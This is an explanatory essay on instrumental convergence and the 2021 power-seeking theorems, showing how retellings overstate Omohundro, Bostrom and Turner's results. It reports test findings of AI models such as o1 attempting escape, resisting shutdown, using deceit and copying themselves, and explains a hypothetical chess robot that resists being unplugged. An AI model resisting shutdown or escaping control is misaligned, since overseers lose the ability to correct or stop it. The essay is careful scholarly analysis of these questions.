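# Overstated retellings of instrumental convergence and the power-seeking theorems

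## What instrumental convergence says and how a retelling can exceed it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with so many different final goals that intelligent agents are likely to pursue them even if their final goals are unrelated. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described such "basic drives" in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its most familiar wording in 2012. It matters in the debate on AI risk because it gives a reason to expect trouble from a machine that nobody meant to be hostile. Researchers have since proved theorems about parts of the thesis, the best known in 2021. Other writers sometimes overstate the thesis and the theorems when retelling them for readers who will never see the originals.

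*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studied idealised agents in simple mathematical environments. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, "most reward functions make it optimal to seek power". In *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, Hastings-Woodhouse (2024) wrote of "formal proofs demonstrating that powerful agents will tend to seek power". This retelling omits the symmetries and turns a result about which behaviour is optimal for most reward functions into a claim about what powerful agents will do. It keeps "tend to", but a more careless retelling could drop that as well and say that AI "has been proven" to seek power. Turner and colleagues had already ruled out that reading in their conclusion, which states that their results "do not mathematically prove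 that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

### Goals, reward functions and policies

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to get something else. In Hastings-Woodhouse's example, a distance runner's final goal is to complete a marathon, so the runner buys new trainers and builds up stamina on harder and harder practice runs. Convergence occurs when agents with quite different final goals need the same intermediate thing. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to a book on superintelligence, compares this to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all have to stop sometimes for fuel. The words "almost" and "sometimes" matter because a driver with a full tank and a short trip doesn't need to stop.

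An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal or a program. To prove theorems about agents, researchers need a more exact way to describe goals, and they usually take one from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores. They model the world as a set of states that the agent moves between by taking actions, a set-up called a Markov decision process (MDP). A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats, either on average reward per step or on total reward with later rewards discounted. With a discount rate of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 three steps ahead counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

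Suppose a cleaning robot stands in the hall of a flat that also has a kitchen, a bathroom and a cupboard. It can move freely between the hall, kitchen and bathroom, but the cupboard door locks behind it permanently. Exactly one of the four rooms gives a reward of 1 per minute and the others give nothing, so there are four possible reward functions. If the reward is in the cupboard, the optimal policy is to go straight in. Under the other three reward functions, it is optimal to stay out of the cupboard, even though none of them penalises entering it.

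The 2021 theorem is similar, with shutdown in place of the cupboard. But three out of four is a proportion of reward functions, not of robots. A manufacturer that wants its robots in cupboards will always choose the fourth reward function, and every robot with an optimal policy will go in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't create an incentive for harmful power-seeking.

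Real systems also rarely have optimal policies. They get their policies through training, which adjusts a system's internal numbers step by step so that behaviour that scores well becomes more frequent. The resulting policy did well enough in training, but it may fall far short of the best one, and it may aim at something other than what the trainers rewarded. For example, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in surroundings full of keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. A theorem about optimal policies doesn't automatically apply to such an agent. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, did prove a result about trained agents, but they needed simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns some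 goal consistent with its training rewards.

### An argument, a theorem and a test

Bostrom's argument for the thesis is conceptual and rests on general considerations about goals. For example, an agent that no longer exists can do nothing to advance its goals, so continued existence usually helps. The argument is only as strong for a particular agent as these considerations are for that agent.

A theorem gives certainty only about the mathematical objects in its assumptions. Its proof doesn't show whether a real system resembles those objects closely enough for the theorem to apply. Turner and colleagues also state plainly that they "make no claims about when large-scale AI power-seeking behavior could become plausible".

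An observation comes from running a real system and recording what happens. In late 2024 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that OpenAI's o1 model attempted to escape when it apparently faced imminent shutdown. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that Apollo was quick to add that this happened in a small percentage of cases, in which the testers had strongly prompted the model to achieve its goal at all costs. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists further tests, by Apollo, Anthropic and Palisade Research, in which agents resisted being switched off, used deceit or pressure to keep running and, a few times, tried to copy themselves to another computer. These results don't depend on any theorem, and the 2021 theorem would still hold if every model in every test had shut down on request.

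Hastings-Woodhouse writes that "very strong theoretical arguments" explain o1's behaviour. The conceptual argument may well explain it, though much of the single-mindedness it assumes came from the prompt. The 2021 theorem can't explain it on its own, because o1 was a trained system and the test didn't show that its policy was optimal for anything.

### Useful, pursued, pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad points out that Bostrom's thesis contains two claims and an inference from one to the other. The usefulness claim (Thorstad calls it Goal Realization) is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The pursuit claim (Goal Pursuit) is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second claim from the first with the single word "implying", and the step is easy to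 miss.

Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. An agent won't necessarily pursue something that is useful for one of its goals, since it may have many goals and be unwilling to sacrifice all the others to that one. Thorstad also mentions, but sets aside, the difficulty that many arguments for the step from usefulness to pursuit assume that an artificial agent is well described as having goals and optimising for them, which may not be obvious.

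Even the pursuit claim is too weak to support a forecast of disaster, because it doesn't specify how much power an agent would pursue. Most people pursue money sometimes, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. The forecast needs a stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

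A defender of the thesis can reply that Thorstad stays out of the bank because he has scruples, and that the two sides disagree about whether a machine would have them. Hastings-Woodhouse argues more generally that empathy, social norms and fear of punishment restrain people, and that engineers have no technical means of ensuring that AI systems adopt the same values. The reply is fair, but it relies on a premise about what else the agent cares about, which isn't part of the usefulness claim. Anyone who reports the usefulness claim as a prediction of behaviour has added that premise without telling the reader.

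Writers use the name "instrumental convergence" for different claims. Of the recent definitions Thorstad collects, those by Adam Bales and colleagues and by Leonard Dung cover only usefulness. In another, Richard Ngo and Bales write "almost any final goal" where Bostrom wrote of a wide range of them. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, calls the definition "very murky" in historical usage and suspects that nobody can fix it. That seems too pessimistic, since Thorstad's three claims are clear enough to assess one at a time. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, built a formal framework to assess the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal and found "at least an element of truth" in the claim. But Tarsney concluded that it might be of limited use for prediction, since it isn't always possible to rank an agent's options by how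 much power they give.

### Five ways to exceed a source

A careful summary of a mathematical result might read, "In this model, optimal agents with a wide range of goals tend to benefit from extra resources." A retelling can overstate this claim in five places, and most of the changes take only a word or two.

One way a retelling can exceed the thesis is by changing "a wide range of goals" to all goals, as in "In this model, optimal agents tend to benefit from extra resources whatever their goals." Crawford (2023) made this change in a summary of the thesis, writing that an AI will seek self-preservation, resources and power "no matter what its ultimate goal is". The change matters in practice because a wide range leaves room for exceptions. If some goals give an agent no reason to gather resources, designers can look for them.

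A retelling can also overstate likelihood, as in "In this model, optimal agents with a wide range of goals will benefit from extra resources." In ordinary English, "tend to" suggests something that happens more often than not. Turner and colleagues use it in a narrower sense, in which optimal policies tend to take an action when it is optimal for most reward functions, and "most" can mean as few as half of those that favour one option over the other. Replacing "tend to" with "will" makes this result sound certain.

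Changing which agents the claim covers is perhaps the easiest overstatement to make by accident. A retelling might say, "In this model, all AI systems with a wide range of goals tend to benefit from extra resources." *Instrumental convergence thesis*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, opens with the goals one might expect from "a broad class of advanced AI systems", but its next sentence describes goals "towards which all intelligent agents would converge". Retellings of the power-seeking theorems make this change by dropping the word "optimal", which removes the distinction between the best possible policy and whatever policy a training run produces.

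The sentence "In this model, optimal agents with a wide range of goals tend to go after extra resources" replaces a claim about what is useful to agents with a claim about what they do. Thorstad illustrates the gap between the two with the difference between wanting money and robbing a bank. Whether the sentence is an overstatement depends on the source. Bostrom did claim that agents pursue resources, so a writer who attributes that claim to him reports him correctly, even if the inference behind it is weak, but Dung's definition doesn't support the claim. The gap is narrow for optimal agents because, by definition, they take whatever action serves their reward function best. If gathering resources is the best action available after counting its drawbacks, they gather resources. The gap is wider for trained systems and people.

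The last change is to delete "In this model". Without that qualifier, "Optimal agents with a wide range of goals tend to benefit from extra resources" looks like a modest claim about the world, but the proof assumes a finite set of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues point out that in most real-world tasks the agent sees only part of its situation. They say they expect their key conclusions to carry over, and they explicitly conjecture that optimal policies for agents with long horizons tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. A retelling that cites the paper as proof that AI will hoard resources presents this conjecture as a theorem.

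Make all five changes and the careful sentence becomes "Any AI will go after extra resources, whatever its goals."

A retelling can overstate its source and still be true. Someone who writes that a theorem has proved that AI agents sometimes try to avoid shutdown misreports the theorem, but Apollo and others have found in tests that some agents do this. The wrong citation still does some harm, because readers who mistake a test result for a theorem will assume that it holds wherever the mathematics does, when it holds for the models and prompts tested.

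## Omohundro and Bostrom: the original wording and the hedges that get lost

Omohundro and Bostrom each state the thesis in several ways, some much bolder than others. A retelling that claims more than Bostrom's formal definition may match a looser sentence of his a few lines earlier, so a fair check has to cover more than the definition.

### Omohundro's list and where it comes from

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm unless people design them carefully. (Most writers date the paper to 2008, when the conference proceedings came out.) He expected "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" to have drives to:

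- model their own operation and improve themselves
- clarify their goals, represent them as a utility function and act like rational economic agents
- protect the utility function from modification, and the system that measures utility from corruption
- protect themselves from harm
- acquire resources and use them efficiently

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. It is much like the reward function of an MDP, though it can score whole futures as well as single states.

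Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008, gives a short version of the derivation. Omohundro starts with any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal and whether the system is built from neural nets, theorem provers or something else. Once such a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software. A better algorithm will help with everything the system does afterwards, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a botched change that altered its goals would do equally lasting damage, so the system also has a reason to understand itself and make its goals explicit before changing itself.

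Omohundro then draws on economics. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of that outcome. Omohundro cites a theorem that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or else be open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for such flaws in itself, including ones that nobody is exploiting yet, and to remove them if doing so doesn't take too many resources. In the limit, it would be a fully rational economic agent.

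The theorem is mathematics, but the claim that real systems will repair themselves until they fit it rests on an informal argument about incentives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was more cautious about a similar claim. A clever bookmaker can drain money from an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability. But an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or never bets, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent, and saves the effort of fixing them.

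The other drives follow once the system has a utility function. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards it only for winning games. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if its owner unplugs it. Resisting the owner would work nine times out of ten and take effort worth ten games. The expected utility is 0 for giving in and 0.9 × 1,000 − 10, or 890, for resisting, so the robot resists. Money is also useful to it because money buys chess books and tutors. It would resist an owner who tried to make it value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

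Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the drive to protect the utility function. The first is a utility function that refers to itself in such a way that rewriting it is the best way to satisfy it. The second is a utility function so large that storing all of it is a burden. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman and found more interesting, is a conflict in which an agent deters attackers by adding a preference for retaliation to its utility function and letting them see the change.

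### What "drive" means, and what would counteract one

Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He likened them to human and animal drives only in that both operate by default. His derivation requires that a system compare expected utilities, not that it have feelings or a survival instinct.

Bostrom thought the word "drive" short and evocative but misleading, because it suggests a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Most people have good reason to file their tax returns, since not filing would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to file. The word "want" needs the same care. Omohundro's first section heading is "AIs will want to self-improve", and the title of Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) contradicts it almost word for word. Yet Salib notes that readers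 can take talk of an AI's goals and fears as metaphor, so long as the system acts as if it had them.

Because of the condition "unless explicitly counteracted", Omohundro's prediction that a chess robot will resist being unplugged applies only to a robot whose designers left out terms that discourage resistance. Suppose the designer adds a term to the utility function that subtracts 2,000 whenever the robot resists its owner. Resisting now has an expected utility of 890 − 2,000, or −1,110, which is worse than 0, so the robot lets the owner pull the plug. In his 2013 post, Omohundro recommended "prosocial terms" of this general kind, along with laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths.

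In practice this would be harder than a subtraction, if only because designers would have to define "resists". Omohundro was much less hopeful about some drives than about others. In the talk he called it "a hopeless task" to keep such systems from improving themselves. He argued that a system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, and that if its designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build a separate program to run the changed version. So although he stated the condition, he argued that nobody could meet it for self-improvement.

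Early in the talk, Omohundro said that a chess robot would show problematic behaviour "unless" its makers designed it very carefully. He then gave his examples as unconditional predictions, beginning with "it will resist being turned off". Readers can easily miss the earlier condition, and anyone who quotes an example without it will misreport him, even if the quotation is accurate.

His shortest version, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), has no such clause. He reasoned that if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, you should try to stay on. This conclusion still depends on the goal. It holds for an agent that cares only about chess, but not for the robot with the added penalty.

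### Bostrom's thesis, clause by clause

Bostrom credited Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the subject but wrote a more guarded definition. He held that "several instrumental values" would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

"Several" limits the thesis to a short list. Bostrom discussed five candidates: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Power isn't a separate item on the list. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that others, including Turner and colleagues, proposed power as a convergent value. Resources and technology are forms of power on most understandings of the word, so attributing the idea to Bostrom is only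 a small inaccuracy, but the 2021 theorem is about a quantity that he never defined.

The phrase "a wide range of final goals" allows for exceptions. *Basic AI drives*, an entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, mentions the goals of using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also assumes a goal that "extends some way into the future", since an agent with nothing left to achieve gains nothing by surviving.

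Still, Bostrom thought the range very wide, and he argued for including goals that look modest. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be quite certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it checks. Each further check makes it slightly more certain. If checking uses up nothing the agent cares about, and no other action has a higher expected utility, it will go on checking and gathering resources for more checks. The argument depends on both conditions. If the agent even mildly dislikes using electricity, for example, at some point another check is no longer worth it.

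"A wide range of situations" means that even an agent with a suitable goal won't always have reason to act on it. Bostrom gave several examples:

- An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own.
- An agent without cheap ways to gather resources may find that the effort isn't worth it.
- An agent that arrives after its rivals have taken everything may have nothing left to colonise.

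The sea squirt is an example from biology. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

"Likely" is weaker than "certain", and Bostrom tied the likelihood to intelligence, by which he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it, so he concentrated on a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons far better than any human. Anyone who applies the thesis to an existing system has to show separately that the system plans well enough.

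"Many intelligent agents" is weaker than "most" and much weaker than "all". Bostrom added that convergent reasons don't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, because a clever agent may pursue the same things in ways nobody has thought of. So the thesis gives some support to the expectation that an AI will look for a way to keep running, but none to a specific forecast such as that it will copy itself to another computer.

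### Bostrom's bolder sentences, and "almost any final goal"

Bostrom was not always so careful. In the sentence just before the formal definition, he wrote that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because they are useful for "almost any final goal". In the abstract he left out "likely", writing that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals".

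In the paper's conclusion, he wrote that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence devoted to calculating the decimals of pi would leave human interests alone, which is a warning rather than a forecast. Soon afterwards he wrote, more boldly, that the behaviour of such an agent "would instantly take a sinister turn", but only if it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

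Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the thesis famous, and its formal version hardly differs from the one in the paper. As Gallow quotes it, "many intelligent agents" became "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents", while "likely" and both wide ranges stayed. The book's best-known line on the subject makes a stronger claim, that the "default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". But Bostrom introduced that line by saying that we can begin to see "the outlines of an argument for fearing" that this is so. Gallow's abstract, which has little room, includes the line without this introduction, but a footnote restores it.

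Comparing these versions shows that one rewording is a milder problem than the plain error it appears to be. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites Bostrom's 2012 paper for the thesis that some subgoals are instrumentally useful for "almost any final goal", where the formal definition uses "a wide range". The difference matters. If 400 of every 1,000 possible goals gave an agent a reason to gather resources, that would be a wide range of goals, but not almost all of them.

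But "almost any final goal" is Bostrom's own phrase, from the sentence before the definition. Thorstad records that Ngo and Bales, in a separate paper, also attribute the "almost any" formulation to Bostrom, and they are right to. Both papers can fairly be criticised for choosing the looser of two neighbouring sentences, since Bostrom offered the other as the formulation of the thesis.

Ngo and colleagues also weakened the thesis by leaving out the claim that agents are likely to pursue these instrumental goals. Their restatement keeps the claim that the goals are useful. They argue separately that AI systems with broad, misaligned goals would tend to seek power.

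| Version | Which goals | Which agents | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2012, formal thesis | "a wide range" | "many" | are "likely" to pursue |
| Bostrom, 2012, preceding sentence | "almost any" | "almost any" | are "likely" to pursue |
| Bostrom, 2012, abstract | "a wide range" | those intelligent enough | "will pursue" |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | "a wide range" | "a broad spectrum" | are "likely" to pursue |
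| Ngo and colleagues, 2022 | "almost any" | not specified | not specified |

No version in the table combines all goals, all agents and "will". The abstract uses "will" and the body of the paper uses "almost any", but a writer who joins the two and then drops "almost" is making a claim that isn't in the paper.

### Shortening a claim and changing it

A one-sentence retelling can't include every condition, but it is fair if everything it asserts follows from the original. "Many advanced AI systems would probably have reason to avoid being switched off" meets this standard, although it omits nearly all of Bostrom's detail. A retelling changes the claim if someone could accept everything in the original and still reject the retelling.

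The EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* gives a nearly accurate one-sentence definition: a tendency that "virtually any AI system" should have by default unless human designers explicitly counteract it. The definition keeps the exception for counteracted tendencies, which most retellings lose, but omits Omohundro's restriction to sufficiently powerful systems. It also mentions only "human designers", while Omohundro had laws and enforcement in mind too.

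The blog Alberta West News (2025) went further on 13 May 2025, when it credited Bostrom with the theory that advanced AIs "will develop" certain shared instrumental goals "regardless of their primary programming". This changes "likely" to "will" and, if "primary programming" means final goals, as it seems to, "a wide range" to all of them. Two sentences later the post softens this to "almost any goal", so its readers, like Bostrom's, saw a stronger and a weaker version within a paragraph. Bostrom's stronger version, however, still included "likely" and "almost".

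Critics can overstate Omohundro's claim as easily as its supporters can. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post of 24 December 2018 by Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research group at Utrecht University, sets out his argument in order to dispute it. The group describes the danger as being that, for goal-seeking systems, "those goals will always justify the means". But Omohundro explains that the chess robot becomes a killer because nothing in its simple utility function "gives a negative weight to murder". With such a weight, the penalty for some means would outweigh the value of the goal. The word "always" leaves out this dependence on the utility function, which a designer could change, and makes the claim easier to refute.

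*Why there will be a robot uprising*, published on the American political site Hot Air on 18 April 2014, quotes Omohundro's chess passage at some length and then says that the more logical a robot is, "the more likely it is to fight you to the death". The alarm comes from Omohundro, who wrote that the robot "will become a killer", but he blamed a utility function that counts only chess wins, not the robot's logic. A perfectly logical robot with a heavy penalty for hurting people would be less likely to fight its owner than an illogical one with the same penalty, because it would apply the penalty correctly every time.

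Gallow says in a footnote that Bostrom hedges most of his claims and flags them as speculative, and that he is less committal than Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has long argued that superintelligence would be lethal. The example is a 2023 sentence in which Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, in anything like current circumstances, is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Yudkowsky was giving his own forecast and attributed it to no one else, so its strong wording isn't a retelling of Bostrom. The forecast depends on Yudkowsky's reasons, and it would be a mistake to cite Bostrom's paper for it.

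## What the 2021 power-seeking theorem proves

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence in ordinary prose, so critics could reply that they were reading human ambition into machines. Turner and colleagues mention that reply in their introduction and set out to clarify the dispute with mathematics. They asked only in which environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They proved several results that hold under different conditions. The result about avoiding shutdown, for example, holds only for agents that maximise average reward.

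### Options, counted in visits

Turner and colleagues model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states and actions, where an action's outcome can be random. They leave the reward function unspecified at first so that they can vary the goal while holding the world fixed.

The paper's running example has eight states. From the start state, the agent can enter the left room, enter the right room, or shut down, and it can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance, a lower state and an upper state. In the right room, the agent can stay forever in either the lower or the upper state. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state but must leave the upper one at the next step. The shutdown state leads only to itself.

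In this setting, an option is a whole future rather than a single move. Turner and colleagues describe each future by how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting less, and call the resulting list a visit distribution. With a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that never moves makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to the same state. That is the only future available in shutdown. An agent in the lower left state has two futures. It can stay there (10 visits) or alternate with the upper state (about 5.3 visits to the lower and 4.7 to the upper). An agent in the lower right state has three futures. It can stay, alternate, or move up and remain there (1 visit to the lower and 9 to the upper).

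A future's value is the sum of each state's reward times the visits to that state. If the lower right state gives a reward of 0.2 and the upper right 0.8, staying is worth 2, alternating about 4.8 and moving up 7.4. Whatever the rewards, alternating is never the single best choice in this example, because settling in the state with the higher reward is always at least as good, so the proofs don't need to include it.

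### POWER

POWER, in capitals, is the paper's technical measure of how well placed an agent is to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and a discount rate γ (the Greek letter gamma), the formula is:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the value of the best future that starts there, and the average is over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front converts the discounted total to a per-step figure and keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With the rewards above, the lower right state scores (7.4 − 0.2) × 0.1/0.9 = 0.8, which is the reward of the better state.

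Now let the reward of every state be an independent random number between 0 and 1. In shutdown the agent collects one such number for ever, so the POWER of shutdown is the average of one number, 1/2. From the lower right state the agent can choose the better of two states and stay there, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers, 2/3. The POWER of the lower left state is somewhat lower, about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because the agent can be in a good upper state only every other step.

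The formula doesn't refer to other agents, so a state could score highly because the agent in it rules a country or has a well-stocked workshop. Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that power-seeking "isn't intrinsically a bad thing", though he thought most ways it could happen would probably be catastrophic for people.

The scores also depend on which reward functions go into the average. If they all give 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, shutdown has a POWER of 1 and the lower right state has a POWER of 0. Because the environment alone doesn't determine which state has more POWER, Turner and colleagues needed a way to say that shutdown has less for most reward functions.

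### What "most" means

The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. If all eight states have different rewards, the orbit has 40,320 members. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has only eight members, one for each state that could have the 1.

Turner and colleagues compare two states by counting how many members of an orbit give each state more POWER than the other. Members that rate the two equally are not counted. One state has more POWER for "most" reward functions if its count is at least as high as the other's in the orbit of every reward function.

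In the eight-member orbit, the lower right state beats shutdown by two members to one, even though it does better in only a quarter of the orbit. It does better when the 1 is in the lower right or the upper right, and shutdown does better when the 1 is at shutdown. The other five members are ties because neither state gives access to the reward.

No one could check every possible orbit this way, so the proof uses a shortcut. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every future in the smaller set into one in the larger. Swapping lower left with lower right, and upper left with upper right, turns "stay in the lower left" into "stay in the lower right", and alternating on the left into alternating on the right. Both results are among the agent's futures on the right, where it can also move up and stay.

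If a reward function makes the lower left state more valuable than the lower right, swapping its rewards in the same way reverses the preference, because everything worth having on the left has a counterpart on the right. The swap turns different reward functions into different ones, so those that favor the left can't outnumber those that favor the right. But more can favor the right. For example, with a reward of 1 in both upper states and 0 elsewhere, the agent on the right can move up and stay, while the agent on the left gets the reward only every other step. This reward function favors the right, and swapping leaves it unchanged, so it isn't paired with one that favors the left.

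### The results and their conditions

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. If the futures available from the first state contain a copy of all the useful futures available from the second, the first has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, at every discount rate. (A future is useful if it is the single best choice for some reward function, which excludes alternating on the right.) If the first state also has a useful future with no counterpart, it is false that the second has at least as much POWER as the first for most reward functions.

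Proposition 6.9 compares two actions when the futures that follow the first contain a copy of those that follow the second. If the agent can't return to its present state after the second action, the first tends to lead to more POWER. And if the agent can reach the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of them now, the first action also tends to be optimal. In the example, going right tends to beat going left on both counts, at every discount rate.

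These two propositions require one option's set of futures to contain an exact copy of the other's. Turner called this "a pretty delicate graphical requirement" on the AXRP podcast, and few real choices meet it. His example was a shopper who can phone a friend either to ask for a lift or to say "I hate you, get out of my life". After the insult, the shopper can still do everything except get a lift, so the futures that follow the insult fit inside those that follow the request.

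Theorem 6.13 is easier to apply, but it covers only agents that maximise average reward per step over an endless future. This average depends only on the pattern the agent eventually settles into, such as staying in one state or going round a loop. If one set of these patterns contains a copy of another set, and the remaining useful patterns share no states with either, then average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set.

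The claim about shutdown comes from Corollary 6.14, which compares one resting state with all the other lasting patterns combined. If the agent can be sure of reaching at least one other resting state, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in the first one.

The corollary also applies to states other than shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to settle there, though they may well pass through. Shutdown differs because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that will end up elsewhere must never enter it.

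"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies this result to Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. If a ghost is close on the left, going left leads to one "game over" state, while other directions keep thousands of lasting outcomes within reach. So average-optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions considered don't resemble the game's normal score.

The result that average-optimal policies tend to stay alive depends on how the model represents the end of a game. Turner and colleagues assume that the "game over" state shows the final position, so different games end in different states. When Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen, Turner replied that average-optimal policies would then not necessarily tend to stay alive. If all games lead to one screen and only the long run counts, every way of playing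 scores the same. Turner agreed with Filan that average-optimal agents would then be a poor model of what to expect from a smart agent, and suggested looking instead at agents that care a lot, but not exclusively, about the distant future.

It is easy to overlook the theorem's restriction to average reward. Thorstad, who is critical of the theorem, writes that in the eight-state example going left tends to beat shutting down at any discount rate, but a small count shows otherwise. There are eight ways to give one state a reward of 0 and the other seven a reward of 1. For any discount rate γ between 0 and 1, shutting down beats going left in two of them, where the 0 is at the left-hand entrance or in the lower left state. Going left beats shutting down in only one, where the 0 is at shutdown, and the other five tie. For an agent that maximises average reward, the single step through the entrance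 doesn't matter, so each option is better in one case. Thorstad explains in a footnote that he left out the average-reward version to keep the mathematics manageable, and his objections don't depend on this error.

### Six arrangements

In the smallest interesting case of Corollary 6.14, an agent can end up in room A, room B or shutdown, and it stays there for good. These three states give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step, in some order.

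| Room A | Room B | Shutdown | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Shutdown |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room B |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room B |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Room A |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Room A |

Shutdown is best in two of the six arrangements, so the agent avoids it in the other four. Turner (2022) does the same calculation with playing cards in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation that reprints the theorem. One box holds one card and another holds two, and the single card is the most valuable in two of the six arrangements.

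Rooms A and B are also each best in only two arrangements, so the agent tends to avoid shutdown in exactly the same sense that it tends to avoid room A. With a thousand end states and a thousand different rewards, each end state, including shutdown, would be best in one arrangement in a thousand. The proportion therefore depends on how many end states the modeller includes. Thorstad uses this in an objection that replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states.

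The table counts arrangements without measuring how often each occurs, so it does not show that an AI has a two-thirds chance of resisting being switched off. Suppose designers want a machine that accepts shutdown, and their efforts make each of the first two rows 40% likely and each of the other four 5% likely. The machine then prefers shutdown 80% of the time, even though it prefers to avoid shutdown in four of the six rows. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their definition of "most" that the definition gives every orbit member equal weight, and that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

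Turning the count into a probability requires an assumption about where goals come from. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we should treat any assignment of values to outcomes as being as likely as the same values in a different order. Under that assumption, the chance that shutdown is best is one in three. Turner and colleagues reason similarly when they write that "in the absence of prior information" one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking when their conditions hold. They also acknowledge that what we know of designers' intentions is such prior information.

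Turner and colleagues say in the paper that their key results apply to individual reward functions as well as to probability distributions over them, which could mislead a reader. They mean that for any reward function, most of the reward functions in its orbit favor power-seeking. An agent with that particular reward function still may not seek power.

Thorstad gives an example for the eight-state environment. Shutdown has a reward of 3, the lower left and upper left states have 2 each, the lower right and upper right states have 1 each, and the remaining states have 0. An agent with these rewards shuts itself down. If the rewards of shutdown and the upper right state are swapped, the agent goes right instead. But we can't infer the first agent's behaviour from the second's, because each maximises its own rewards.

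### When seeking POWER is a detour

An agent that pursues its goals as well as possible does not always put itself in the best position to achieve them. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, where they say plainly that the opposite intuition is wrong, although the paper's title sounds like a general law and perhaps even a truism.

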